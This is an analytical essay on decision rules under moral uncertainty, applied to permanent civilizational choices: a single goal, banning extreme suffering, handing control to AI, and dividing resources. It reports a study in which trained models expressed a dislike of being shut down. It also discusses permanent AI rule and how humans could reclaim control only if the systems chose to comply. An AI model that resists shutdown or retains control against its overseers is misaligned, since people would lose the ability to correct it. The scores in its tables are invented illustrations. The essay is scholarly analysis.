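Whether k should change at all depends on what it represents. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that a theory's numbers express only the ratios between its differences in value. Multiplying them all by 4 gives another representation of the same theory, and nothing in the theory favours either one. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with total and average utilitarianism. If the two theories are scaled to assign equal stakes in a world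 with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision about population, whereas average utilitarianism does if the stakes are equal in a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people.

The supporter could instead claim that the gap between the options is larger than the table shows. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, guesses that a world optimized for a compromise among reasonable moral theories would be less than a tenth as valuable as a world optimized for the right theory. If the other three options scored only 10 on total welfare, each would have a largest regret of 90, and One goal would win for any k above 1.06.

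But the same essay contains a good argument against choosing the theory now. Totalism judges a population by its total welfare, while critical-level theories hold that an extra happy life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. The best critical-level world might have about 1% of the achievable value by totalist standards, and the best totalist world might be actively bad by critical-level standards. One goal therefore earns its score of 100 only if it uses the right version of total welfare. Suppose we split that view into these two versions, let One goal serve totalism and score 0 on the critical-level version, and leave the remaining scores as they were. Multiplying both columns by k no longer helps One goal, because raising the stakes of both versions also raises the regret from choosing the wrong one. Its regret on the critical-level version is 75k, three times Procedure's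 largest regret on either version, so minimax regret never selects it.

### Fanaticism and infinite stakes

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a view with very little credence can control the choice by assigning enormous stakes. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. It has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties that scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though it is almost sure of the theory that favors the left. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the greatest degree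 their definition allows. They consider maximin extremely vulnerable to fanaticism too, because it disregards credence.

On the shared table, One goal wins on expected score with a credence of only one in a million in total welfare if k exceeds about 2.6 million. Supporters could easily propose a k that large. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure too literally.

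This feature is hard to remove without losing something valuable. Makins observes that a rule sensitive to stakes is, for the same reason, open to "swamping" by improbable theories. People wear seatbelts because an unlikely crash would be terrible, and many would want an unlikely but grave moral wrong to count in the same way. If a rule lets low-credence views matter when the stakes are high enough, someone has to decide when the stakes are too high.

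Infinite stakes can also leave the rule unable to rank the options. Suppose that on one view self-government is absolute, so permanently binding others is infinitely wrong. At any positive credence in that view, One goal, Ban and Procedure each have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the rule selects Wait. But even a tiny credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to leave extreme suffering unforbidden lowers Wait to minus infinity too, and the rule can no longer rank the options. Maximin and minimax regret fail in the same way once every option has an infinite loss on some view. Separate bars still work, because an absolutely forbidden option fails on the view that forbids it.

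Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the fanatical verdict or giving such theories no more than infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both options. If one's credence is zero, no evidence could change one's mind, yet one can imagine relevant evidence, such as every well-informed peer coming to accept an absolutist theory after long reflection. Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts, such as whether an infinitely good heaven exists, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there either. The standard remedy is to put upper and lower bounds on every theory's scores, but this makes present choices depend oddly on how much value the past contained.

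MacAskill and colleagues also suggest being unsure how an absolutist theory compares with others. Suppose someone can save ten lives by telling a lie, and has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying. The ban may make lying infinitely worse than an ordinary harm, or it may make lying an ordinary wrong and treat saving lives as a tie-breaker with almost no weight. If the person gives the second comparison even one ninety-ninth as much credence as the ban itself, expected choiceworthiness recommends the lie. This verdict is sensible, though they admit they find the first comparison more natural.

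### Ways to limit the influence of scale

Some remedies rescale every view so that k cancels out. MacAskill and colleagues defend this for theories that cannot be compared, arguing that equally credible theories should have equal say. They reject Ted Lockhart's method, which makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size for every theory. A person might have 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Lockhart's method would treat a single lie as being as bad as that outcome, so the person must not lie to a murderer at the door to save their family.

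They prefer to equalize variance, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on any choice. If we plot theories as points, with one axis for each option, a theory's distance from the nearest such uniform theory is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from a theory with no influence.

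On the invented table, both methods select Procedure when the credences are equal, whatever k is. They also lower the credence in total welfare that One goal needs, which opponents of One goal may not expect. The total-welfare scores span only 50 points, compared with 90 and 95 for the other views, so rescaling stretches them. The required credence drops from 0.72 to about 0.60 if we equalize variance over the four options, and to about 0.58 if we equalize ranges. A civilization could avoid this by calculating variance over every choice it might ever face. But total welfare could then still dominate this choice, because its scores would be furthest apart for a permanent commitment of all resources.

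Giving theories equal say also needs a justification. MacAskill and colleagues accept Andrew Sepielli's point that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If more is at stake according to the total welfare theory, equalizing discards that information. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that comparisons should come from the content of the theories, including the claims that justify their values, rather than from a formula imposed on them. Makins proposes asking how much a person would desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true. This keeps extreme theories from determining the choices of people who don't care about them in proportion. For a permanent commitment, the proposal has a serious drawback, because the desires would belong to the generation making the choice and not to the people it binds.

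Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale but change the average. One of their rules discards extreme evaluations before averaging, and another chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted median. They prove that the median rule is not fanatical. With equal credences, the rule never selects One goal on the invented table, because two of One goal's three scores are 0. But if the credence in total welfare rises to 0.51, One goal's median becomes 100 and it wins, however terrible it is on the other views. A bare majority of credence seems far too little to justify an irreversible choice.

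Voting has a similar weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained artificial agents in simple simulated dilemmas where theories spend a limited budget of votes, weighted by credence, across a series of decisions. They found that a theory may spend as much on a trivial decision as on a grave one, and that an option no theory ranks first may have no chance of winning. Procedure is such an option. If each theory spent its whole budget on its first choice, total welfare could win all resources with a credence of 0.34 against two rivals at 0.33 each. A permanent commitment makes this worse, because a theory has no reason to save votes when there may be no later decision to spend them on. Ecoffet and Lehman also describe a voting system based on variance, which allows compromise but which they found to be less resistant to irrelevant alternatives.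 Some such defect is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that a deterministic voting system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives must be a dictatorship.

Bargaining removes the effect of scale without requiring anyone to choose a unit. In John Nash's solution, each party's gain is the amount by which an option improves on what happens without an agreement, and the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains. Multiplying one view's scores by k multiplies every product by k, so the ranking stays the same. But the result depends on what is assumed to happen without an agreement. If that outcome scores 0 on every view, Procedure wins with 286,875 against 270,000 for Ban and 0 for One goal. If the parties wait when they disagree, Wait is already the best outcome under self-government, so no agreement benefits everyone and Wait prevails.

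### Handing control to AI systems that look for the good

The second version tries to avoid choosing a moral theory. Matthew Adelstein, under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the essay on handoff while a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should revise their values through philosophical reflection. He thinks AI could become more virtuous than people, because its builders can aim for virtue, whereas humans evolved without that aim. He thinks it could also become more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle decisions that humans would be too slow to deliberate about.

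His case against leaving people in charge with AI advisers is that they might not be motivated to follow good advice. Past societies made terrible moral errors, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Yet people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change what they do. People would probably most dislike the recommendations that mattered most. He compares a human veto to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But this assumes that the AI is the better moral judge, and unlike in chess, there is no agreed way to tell whether the AI or the human has made the better decision.

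He would hand over most decisions only to systems that had shown good motives, coherent preferences, skill at philosophy and success with lower-stakes decisions. He would have these systems pursue whatever is objectively good or, if nothing is, a compromise among moral theories, weighted by the share of people who would hold each one after ideal reflection. In his example, if half of people would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of theories.

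The values people would hold after such reflection are often called extrapolated values. Bentham's Bulldog argues that they matter to people now, just as someone about to drink poison has a reason to stop even before learning what is in the glass. But learning about the poison changes only the drinker's belief about how to stay alive. Moral reflection might change what a person ultimately wants, and it isn't obvious that people have a reason to serve wants they don't yet have. Equally careful methods of reflection might also lead to different values. If so, the instruction leaves the choice of method to the systems or their builders.

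It is uncertain whether AI could do this work. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the sequel, Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein) gives about a 60% chance that AI systems could, even in principle, answer important moral questions correctly. He suggests that philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the best systems could then grade their successors. This assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. He also describes Carl Shulman's plan to train AI systems with different methods of reasoning, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those on ethics. He acknowledges that both plans could fail, because ideal Kantians and ideal utilitarians might reason equally well without ever converging, and because moral truth might depend on having the right starting intuitions, which tests in mathematics or forecasting would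 not reveal. Forethought's summary of a podcast with Adelstein notes that his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, was sceptical about AI systems repeatedly evaluating one another. It also warns that people might train away conclusions that looked weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

Capture by powerful people is a different kind of failure. To prevent it, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project, or a rule that the leading companies' systems must agree on a plan before they receive power. A commenter on Forethought's site replied that whoever can rewrite the systems could seize every institution at once, and that a conspiracy could manipulate several models as well as one. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems under such control would not be virtuous, so his proposal would not cover them. That answer is consistent with his definition, but a civilization deciding whether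 to hand over control would still have to tell virtuous systems from captured ones.

### Scoring delegation

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delegation scores 95 on every view if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With equal credences, Procedure's expected score is 68.3, so delegation beats it if the chance of success exceeds 68.3/95, or about 0.72. The 60% odds fall short of that, and the chance of success would be lower still, because those odds concern only whether anyone could build such systems in principle. A real attempt would also have to avoid misalignment and capture.

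Failure might score above 0, though. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems that missed the moral truth to come closer to it than people would. With a 0.6 chance of success, delegation beats Procedure if failure scores above about 28. So people who agree on the odds could still disagree about delegation if some expect failure to mean a thoughtful but mistaken ruler and others expect a hostile one.

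If the civilization can only say that the chance of success is between 0.5 and 0.9, and failure scores 0, delegation's expected score ranges from 47.5 to 85.5. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit both delegation and Procedure. Gamma-maximin chooses Procedure, because Procedure's 68.3 is higher than delegation's minimum of 47.5.

Maximin and minimax regret reject delegation if failure counts as a possible state, no matter how unlikely it is. Delegation's lowest score is 0, and its largest regret is 100, which occurs under the total-welfare view when delegation fails and One goal would have succeeded. Although minimax regret would never select delegation, offering it changes the choice between the other options. Successful delegation raises the best score under the suffering-first view from 90 to 95, which raises Procedure's largest regret from 45 to 50 and ties it with Ban.

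### Whether self-government could approve

All these calculations assume that successful delegation scores 95 on self-government. But successful delegation is permanent rule by kind and well-informed decision-makers, which seems to be exactly what self-government forbids. If it scores 0 instead, delegation averages 63.3 even when success is certain, and Procedure has the higher average. To match Procedure, successful delegation must score at least 15 on self-government if success is certain, and about 38 if the chance of success is 0.9.

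Bentham's Bulldog replies that if digital minds come to outnumber people and deserve political rights, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise most of the population. He adds that citizens already delegate to representatives, and that each generation eventually gives way to the next. He also suggests letting humans keep nearby resources while AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe.

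The argument about digital minds is the strongest, but it supports giving them votes, not giving permanent authority to a particular set of AI systems. Voters can remove representatives, and the next generation can reject its parents' plans. Another reader on Forethought's site noted that humans might find little difference between being ruled by a single enlightened AI and being 1% of the electorate in a simulated republic.

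He also argues that the benefits would outweigh the loss, since delegation might help billions of beings for each person who lost political power. This repeats the multiplication by k. The argument works if the view that values self-government counts its loss as finite and tradable against welfare, but not if that view forbids permanent rule over others. Anyone who accepts the trade should also explain why a far less credible theory with even larger numbers would not override delegation.

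A reversible handoff would answer much of the objection. If handoff comes early, Bentham's Bulldog favours a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. He doesn't accept that permanence makes AI control inherently riskier than human control, because humans can also lock in bad institutions and either group could later pass power to the other. But the AI systems would be far more capable than the people asking for power back, so the process would work only as long as the systems chose to comply. If the process did work reliably, the handoff would not be a permanent commitment.

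### What later people could still decide

If a civilization fixed total welfare as its goal, later generations could decide only how to produce more of it. They could replace a farming method or an energy source, and perhaps correct a mistaken theory of welfare if the founders had left that open. They could not give up some welfare for more liberty, or change the goal if they concluded it was wrong. If there were eight acceptable long-run arrangements and only one served the goal, retained choice would be 1/8.

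Under delegation, the AI systems could still reach any of the eight arrangements, so retained choice would be 1, the same as for Wait at the moment of decision. But humans could only make arguments that the systems were free to reject, and decide whatever the systems left to them. So for delegation, the fraction has to count only the arrangements that later people could bring about themselves. Without a dependable right to take back control, that number might be zero.

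## Permanently banning extreme suffering

The Ban option forbids anyone to create a being that undergoes extreme involuntary suffering, whether it is a human, an animal or a digital mind. Future people can never repeal this rule, but they decide everything else.

Even a rule this short is hard to draft. Read literally, it forbids having children, because any child might develop an agonizing disease. The rule would have to specify how likely the suffering must be, and whether the creator must intend it or only foresee it. The word "involuntary" permits painful medical treatment that people choose, but a developer could train a digital mind to say that it consents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes commercial pressures that could lead developers to train AI systems to express a preference for servitude. People who accept the rule may still disagree about how bad suffering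 must be to count as extreme.

### Why worst-case rules favour it

In the shared table of invented scores, Ban scores 50 under total welfare, 90 under suffering first and 60 under self-government. Maximin and gamma-maximin select it because it does not score terribly under any view. People who hold these views can also accept the ban for different reasons. Under total welfare, agony counts as a loss, and since digital minds could be easy to copy, one careless project might create agony on an enormous scale. Supporters of self-government can object that a being created to suffer had no say in the matter.

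*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025), which discusses cases such as pandemic lockdowns, suggests that decision-makers imagine how a choice might turn out, judge each outcome by several moral theories, and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under even one credible theory. This method does not clearly favour Ban. A future full of tormented minds would surely be unacceptable by this test, but a future under a permanent police power might be too.

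Ban narrowly beats Procedure under maximin, with a lowest score of 50 to Procedure's 45. The two would tie if Ban's score fell by 5 points on total welfare, 15 on self-government, or 45 on suffering first. On expected score, Ban beats Procedure only if the credence in suffering first exceeds about 0.36, regardless of how the remaining credence is split between the other two views.

Supporters of total welfare have a serious objection to the ban. Suppose a life would contain one hour of foreseeable agony and a century of joy. The ban forbids creating someone with that life, even though they might be very glad to exist. Any view that weighs suffering against other goods implies that some gain would be large enough to justify some agony, but a permanent ban forbids that agony however large the gain. If this objection reduced Ban's total-welfare score from 50 to 44, Procedure would be the maximin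 choice.

Supporters of self-government may agree that nobody should create such beings but still reject the ban, because they object to giving anyone permanent power to enforce it.

### Which systems can suffer

The ban also has to define which beings it covers. A definition that is too narrow lets people legally keep creating minds that suffer, while one that is too broad forbids creating minds that would have been happy or machines that feel nothing.

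Researchers have not agreed on a definition of extreme suffering. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) builds on fourteen computational indicators of consciousness that Butlin and colleagues derived in 2023 from several scientific theories. It groups these and other indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare, then uses thresholds to decide which protections people owe an AI system. The indicators rest on computational functionalism, the hypothesis that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the system is made of. Researchers can drop this hypothesis if it fails, but a permanent ban that used the same indicators would fix it in law. If consciousness requires a living body, the ban would protect machines that feel nothing.

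The indicators are also inconclusive about existing systems. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, a 2026 study that combines such evidence across different perspectives on consciousness, found that the evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens and counted against it in the large language models of 2024. But the evidence against consciousness in those models was much weaker than against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and under some perspectives it favoured consciousness in the language models.

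Forecasts do not settle the matter either. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 67 specialists who gave a median probability of 20% that digital minds would be created by 2030. Another survey, of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, found median estimates between 25% and 30% that AI would have subjective experience by 2034. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that current language agents may already meet the conditions for consciousness if global workspace theory is right. That theory holds that a mental state becomes conscious when many parts of the mind can use it.

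Asking AI systems whether they can suffer is unlikely to settle the question. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on models that were trained to claim consciousness and then expressed preferences that were not in the training data, including a dislike of being shut down. If training can produce such statements, they are weak evidence of feeling. Companies also have reasons to distort the evidence in both directions, because customers may want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners may prefer systems that deny having any.

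Overlooking sentience and falsely attributing it are both harmful errors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, who favour precaution towards beings that might be sentient, with Anil Seth, who warns that attributing consciousness falsely could hamper efforts to control AI, waste resources and lead to the exploitation of vulnerable users.

A clear definition could still be wrong. A reader of the essay *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* proposed counting a system as a person only if it carries its own history, maintains its own form when disturbed, and bears the consequences of what it does. The reader thought outsiders could test all three conditions, but a mind that suffered terribly for a minute and kept no history would count as a tool. The essay warns that developers might exploit loopholes in such definitions and suppress ways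 to detect the relevant features. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that digital minds may differ from humans in ways that make current human norms a poor fit.

Some advocates of strong restrictions want them to be temporary. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks people have a duty to minimize the risk of an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in conscious suffering in machines. According to *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary of his argument, he proposes a global moratorium on creating artificial consciousness. In *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, Metzinger calls for a ban on all AI research until people can ensure that conscious machines will not have hellish lives. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours preventing digital minds only until conditions are met, such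 as having good evidence about which systems have minds and what their interests are. Its main argument is that the reasons for prevention, including scientific ignorance and public indifference, may disappear.

This reason for a time limit applies to digital minds in general, but much less to extreme suffering, because better science would not make it acceptable to create a mind in torment. However, until people can tell which digital minds suffer, an enforceable ban might have to forbid all digital minds. Later people would have much better reasons to regret making that broader ban permanent.

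### How a wrong definition changes the choice

Suppose a wrong definition lowers Ban's suffering-first score from 90 to 30. This is the same as Wait's score on that view, so we are assuming that a badly worded ban prevents no more suffering than no ban. If the chance of a wrong definition is q, Ban's expected suffering-first score is 90 − 60q. Maximin selects Ban until q exceeds 0.75, when that score falls below Procedure's 45.

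We could instead treat the right and wrong definitions as separate states. Ban's lowest score is then 30, and maximin chooses Procedure even if q is one in a million.

| Rule | Error averaged within suffering first | Right and wrong definitions as separate states |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ban until q exceeds 0.75 | Procedure at any q above 0 |
| Minimax regret | Procedure | Procedure |
| Minimax regret without One goal | Ban until q exceeds about 0.17 | Ban at any q below 1 |
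| Gamma-maximin, credences from 0.2 to 0.6 | Ban until q exceeds about 0.08 | Procedure, if q could be anything from 0 to 1 |
| Robust satisficing, bar of 50 | Ban until q exceeds about 0.67, then a tie | Ban, which passes in three states out of four |

Treating "the definition is right" and "the definition is wrong" as separate states, instead of averaging them, hurts Ban under maximin. It helps Ban under minimax regret when One goal is unavailable, because choosing Procedure gives up 45 points on the suffering-first view if the definition is right, and averaging would shrink that regret.

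The choice between averaging and maximin depends partly on whether a wrong definition is a factual or a moral mistake. If the mistake is about which systems feel pain, and people can estimate its probability, averaging seems natural. If it is about which experiences matter morally, the competing definitions look more like separate moral views, so maximin would count each one separately. People may be unable to tell which kind of mistake they are making about digital minds.

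Averaging also assumes that suffering first is indifferent to risk. Van de Poel points out that the usual approach settles factual uncertainty within each theory before adding moral uncertainty, although theories may handle factual uncertainty differently. One suffering-first view might accept the average, while another might judge a ban by the victims it could fail to protect. Defenders of the usual approach can reply that these are two theories, but maximin would then have to include both, and the stricter one would give Ban a score of 30.

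A compromise is to give only a range for q. Worst-case rules then use the top of the range, so maximin chooses Ban if there is a defensible upper limit below 0.75. Treating the definitions as separate states gives maximin the same result as a range from 0 to 1, which would mean there is no useful evidence about whether the definition is right. That seems too pessimistic for humans and familiar animals, but it is closer to the truth for digital minds.

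People should apply the same method to every option. Procedure's 45 on suffering first presumably averages over later voters who forbid extreme suffering and later voters who permit it. If those outcomes score 80 and 10 and are equally likely, treating them as separate states lowers Procedure's minimum to 10. Wait's 30 would split in a similar way, and Ban would again have the best worst case, provided that its scores on the other two views don't average in any outcome below 30. So the slightest chance of error makes maximin reject Ban only if we examine Ban's possible failures and ignore those of the other options.

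An overly broad definition could forbid many happy digital minds. Suppose this cut Ban's total-welfare score from 50 to 20. Even with averaging, maximin would then favor Procedure once the chance of this error exceeded one in six. Drafters who widened the definition to be safe could therefore make Ban lose under maximin, the most cautious rule.

### The torture ban as a model

International law already contains a rule of this kind, the prohibition of torture, which it treats as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) defines such a norm as one that the community of states as a whole accepts as non-derogable and as open to change only by a later norm of the same character. States may not set a non-derogable rule aside, even by agreement. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, a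 state cannot escape the norm by objecting persistently, and no special circumstances excuse a breach.

Such a norm can still change, so the torture ban is not a permanent commitment in the sense used here. The Commission requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" of states, but not unanimity. A ban that covered digital minds might struggle to win such a majority, since survey results cited in *Why digital minds could be a big deal* suggest that people are unlikely to reach a consensus about these minds.

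The Commission's conclusions also leave the content of each norm to other sources of law, so the prohibition can stay in force while courts work out what counts as torture. A ban on extreme suffering could likewise fix the prohibition and let later generations revise the definitions. But a majority could then exclude unpopular beings by deciding that their suffering did not count.

Lawyers still argue about what makes these norms special. Haque (2022) argues that their moral function explains them, not their non-derogability. Völkerrechtsblog's *One step forward two steps back* criticizes the Commission for taking its list of norms from its own earlier studies without applying the test it had just set out. The UN General Assembly (2023) took note of the Commission's conclusions and the range of states' comments on them.

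The torture ban's high legal status has not guaranteed obedience. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia affirmed that status in *Furundžija*, as did a United States court in *Siderman de Blake v. Argentina*. Both cases arose from torture or allegations of it. Compliance is hard to measure because governments that torture usually do so in secret and deny it. The Commission says that states must cooperate through lawful means to end gross or systematic breaches and must not help maintain the resulting situation, but no world police force enforces these duties.

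Weak enforcement leaves victims unprotected, but it also limits the damage from a badly worded ban. If AI systems enforced a permanent ban perfectly, they would also enforce any mistakes in it.

### What enforcement would need

In every country, enforcers would have to inspect any computer that could run a mind, recognize extreme suffering in the software and stop it. Gaps in enforcement would matter because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, countries without legal protections for digital beings could pull ahead of countries that have them. It also suggests that blackmailers could threaten to create suffering minds to extort people who care about such minds. AI surveillance and "treaty bots", which would verifiably enforce agreements between parties, might close some of these gaps. But if settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as the paper suggests,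 the first settlers would have to take the means of enforcement with them.

Weaker measures would need less power. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* describes a universal ban on digital minds as difficult or impossible at present. Its alternatives include compulsory evaluations before release, licences, and taxes that rise with the evidence that a system deserves moral consideration. Later governments could correct these measures, but the measures would only make suffering minds less common, which would not satisfy people who think none should be allowed.

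An institution that could search every computer could also enforce many other rules, so Ban leaves other matters open only if the enforcer restrains itself. If capture by a faction would cut Ban's self-government score from 60 to 0, a one-in-four chance of capture would lower its expected score to 45 and erase Ban's lead over Procedure under maximin.

Even with an honest enforcer and a correct definition, Ban would rule out some arrangements that people might find acceptable. Suppose there are eight acceptable arrangements. One permits some agony in exchange for a larger gain, and another consists of independent communities with no common enforcer. Ban rules out both, so its retained choice is 6/8. If an overly broad definition also forbade all digital minds, and four of the remaining six arrangements depended on them, retained choice would fall to 2/8, not far above the 1/8 that remained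 after fixing total welfare as the only goal.

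## Dividing resources permanently among moral views

A civilization that cannot agree on one goal could divide its resources among moral views instead. Supporters of each view would get a permanent share, perhaps a region of space, and decide how to use it. This would leave something for those who would get nothing if the civilization pursued a single goal. But someone would have to set the size of each share, and nobody could correct it later.

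### How large each share would be

Suppose there are n moral views, and each view's score depends only on its own share. Let x<sub>i</sub> be view i's share of all resources, and let w<sub>i</sub> be its stake, the score it would reach if it received all resources. Assume that scores are proportional to shares and that all views use one scale, an assumption that was already a problem for One goal. View i then scores w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, and its regret is w<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>).

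Minimax regret evens out these regrets, because if one view's regret were larger than the rest, moving some resources to that view would reduce the maximum. At the best split every regret therefore equals the same number L, so x<sub>i</sub> = 1 − L/w<sub>i</sub>. The shares have to add up to 1, which gives

L = (n − 1) / (1/w<sub>1</sub> + … + 1/w<sub>n</sub>).

If all n views have equal stakes, each gets 1/n of the resources. For three views with stakes of 2, 1 and 1, L is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. With stakes of 10, 1 and 1, the shares are about 90%, 5% and 5%.

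The formula holds only if no share is negative. With stakes of 3, 3 and 1, it would give the third view −20%, so the rule gives that view nothing and splits everything equally between the other two. The third view then loses 1 point, while each of the others still loses 1.5. The rule can therefore leave a view with nothing, even if it is the most credible of the three.

Maximin evens out the views' scores instead of their regrets, so it gives a smaller share to a view with a higher stake, whereas minimax regret gives that view a larger one. With stakes of 2, 1 and 1, maximin gives 20%, 40% and 40%. The two rules agree only when the stakes are equal. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a similar result that Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal found for investors. When uncertainty is high and similar for every option, an even split comes close to maximizing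 the lowest expected value.

Maximizing expected score does use credences, but with linear scores it gives everything to the view with the highest product of credence and stake, because each unit of resources adds most to the total there. If each view's score is instead the logarithm of its share, doubling a share adds the same amount whether the share is small or large. At the best split, moving a little from one view to another gains nothing. This requires the ratio of credence to share to be the same for every view, so the shares equal the credences.

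| | Linear scores | Logarithmic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | everything to one view | shares equal to credences |
| Minimax regret | 1/n each if stakes are equal | 1/n each |

Logarithmic scores suit some moral views better than others. Twice the resources could probably support twice as many happy lives, so total welfare seems to grow almost linearly with resources. Self-government may require only enough resources for a community to run its own affairs, and more may add little.

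Under robust satisficing, the best split depends on how much each view needs. If each of three views needs 40% of all resources for a good enough outcome, an equal split satisfies none of them, while a split of 40%, 40% and 20% satisfies two. The rule does not determine which view should go unsatisfied. It also assigns no value to the leftover 20%, which could go to any of the three without changing the number of views satisfied.

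### Diversifying against error

Economists have studied the same problem for uncertain facts. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who must assign people to treatment A or treatment B without knowing which is better. Let M(A) be the most by which A could beat B, and M(B) the most by which B could beat A. Minimax regret assigns a fraction M(B)/[M(A) + M(B)] of people to B. The formula for L similarly divides resources between two moral views, giving view 1 a share of w<sub>1</sub>/(w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>). Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, shows that minimax regret divides the population in a large class of such problems.

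Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the appeal of diversifying with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that will kill everyone without treatment. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks people could reasonably argue for either policy.

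His case for splitting is stronger when the disease comes in two waves, because the first wave shows which treatment works and patients in the second can then receive it. In another example, a school district tries a new programme on 32.5% of its students, then raises the proportion each year as results come in, reaching every student after four years. A permanent division would have kept the programme at 32.5%. People would also learn less about ethics from a permanent division among moral views than they learn about medicine from a trial. Comparing regions might show which institutions produce happy lives, but not whether happy lives matter more than self-government.

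Manski also discusses the objection that diversification treats equals unequally. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, even though they end up with different ones. He adds that American states already have different laws. But Americans can move to another state or vote to change the laws in their own. People born in a distant star system might be unable to leave, and a permanent charter could prevent them from changing the system's purpose.

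### Shares in proportion to credence

Some philosophers think a person's credences should determine the shares directly. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. If she spends d% on deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, so maximizing it means giving everything to deworming. They think she should instead give 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. They note that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization, already divides its giving among several "worldviews".

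Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* independently develops a version of this idea. It models each theory as an owner who receives a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The owners may spend their shares as they like and make contracts with one another. Lloyd considers the worry that splitting is merely a bias, like one seen in investors. When offered four bond funds and one stock fund, they often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and when the numbers are reversed, they often put four fifths into stocks. Lloyd answers that his intuition in favour of dividing resources among moral theories survives reflection much better than the intuition behind such investments. Still, giving moral views equal shares would make the division depend on how the views are counted. If there were three views, splitting the suffering-first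 view into three variants would raise its combined share from a third to 60%.

Neither proposal supports a permanent split. In the fuller text of Lloyd's paper, published by the Happier Lives Institute, the shares follow the decision-maker's current credences. If someone largely abandons a theory, that theory's owner loses most of its influence, including any gained by contract. Lloyd says it is inappropriate to be governed by "the dead hand" of past credences. A civilization that permanently divided space 60–40 would be governed that way if it later lost nearly all confidence in the larger owner's theory.

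### When scores depend on other regions

The formula for L assumes that each view's score depends only on its own share, which is plainly false for suffering first. People who give priority to preventing agony also care about agony in regions that others control. Manski describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Governments could diversify by setting different emissions rules for different firms, but carbon emitted anywhere affects the whole planet. The assumption is doubtful for the other views too, because total welfare includes happy lives wherever they are, and permanent rule over anyone is objectionable under self-government.

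The shared table of invented scores shows how much depends on this. The highest scores on total welfare, suffering first and self-government are 100, 90 and 95. If these are the stakes and only a view's own share counts toward its score, minimax regret gives the three views about 37%, 30% and 33% of the resources. The largest regret is then 63, higher than under Procedure (45), Ban (50) or Wait (60).

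Suppose that supporters of total welfare run their region as One goal, supporters of suffering first choose Ban, and supporters of self-government choose Wait, and that the whole division's score on each view is the average of the regional scores, weighted by size. The split with the smallest maximum regret becomes 23%, 47% and 30%. It scores about 62, 52 and 57 on the three views, with a regret of about 38 on each.

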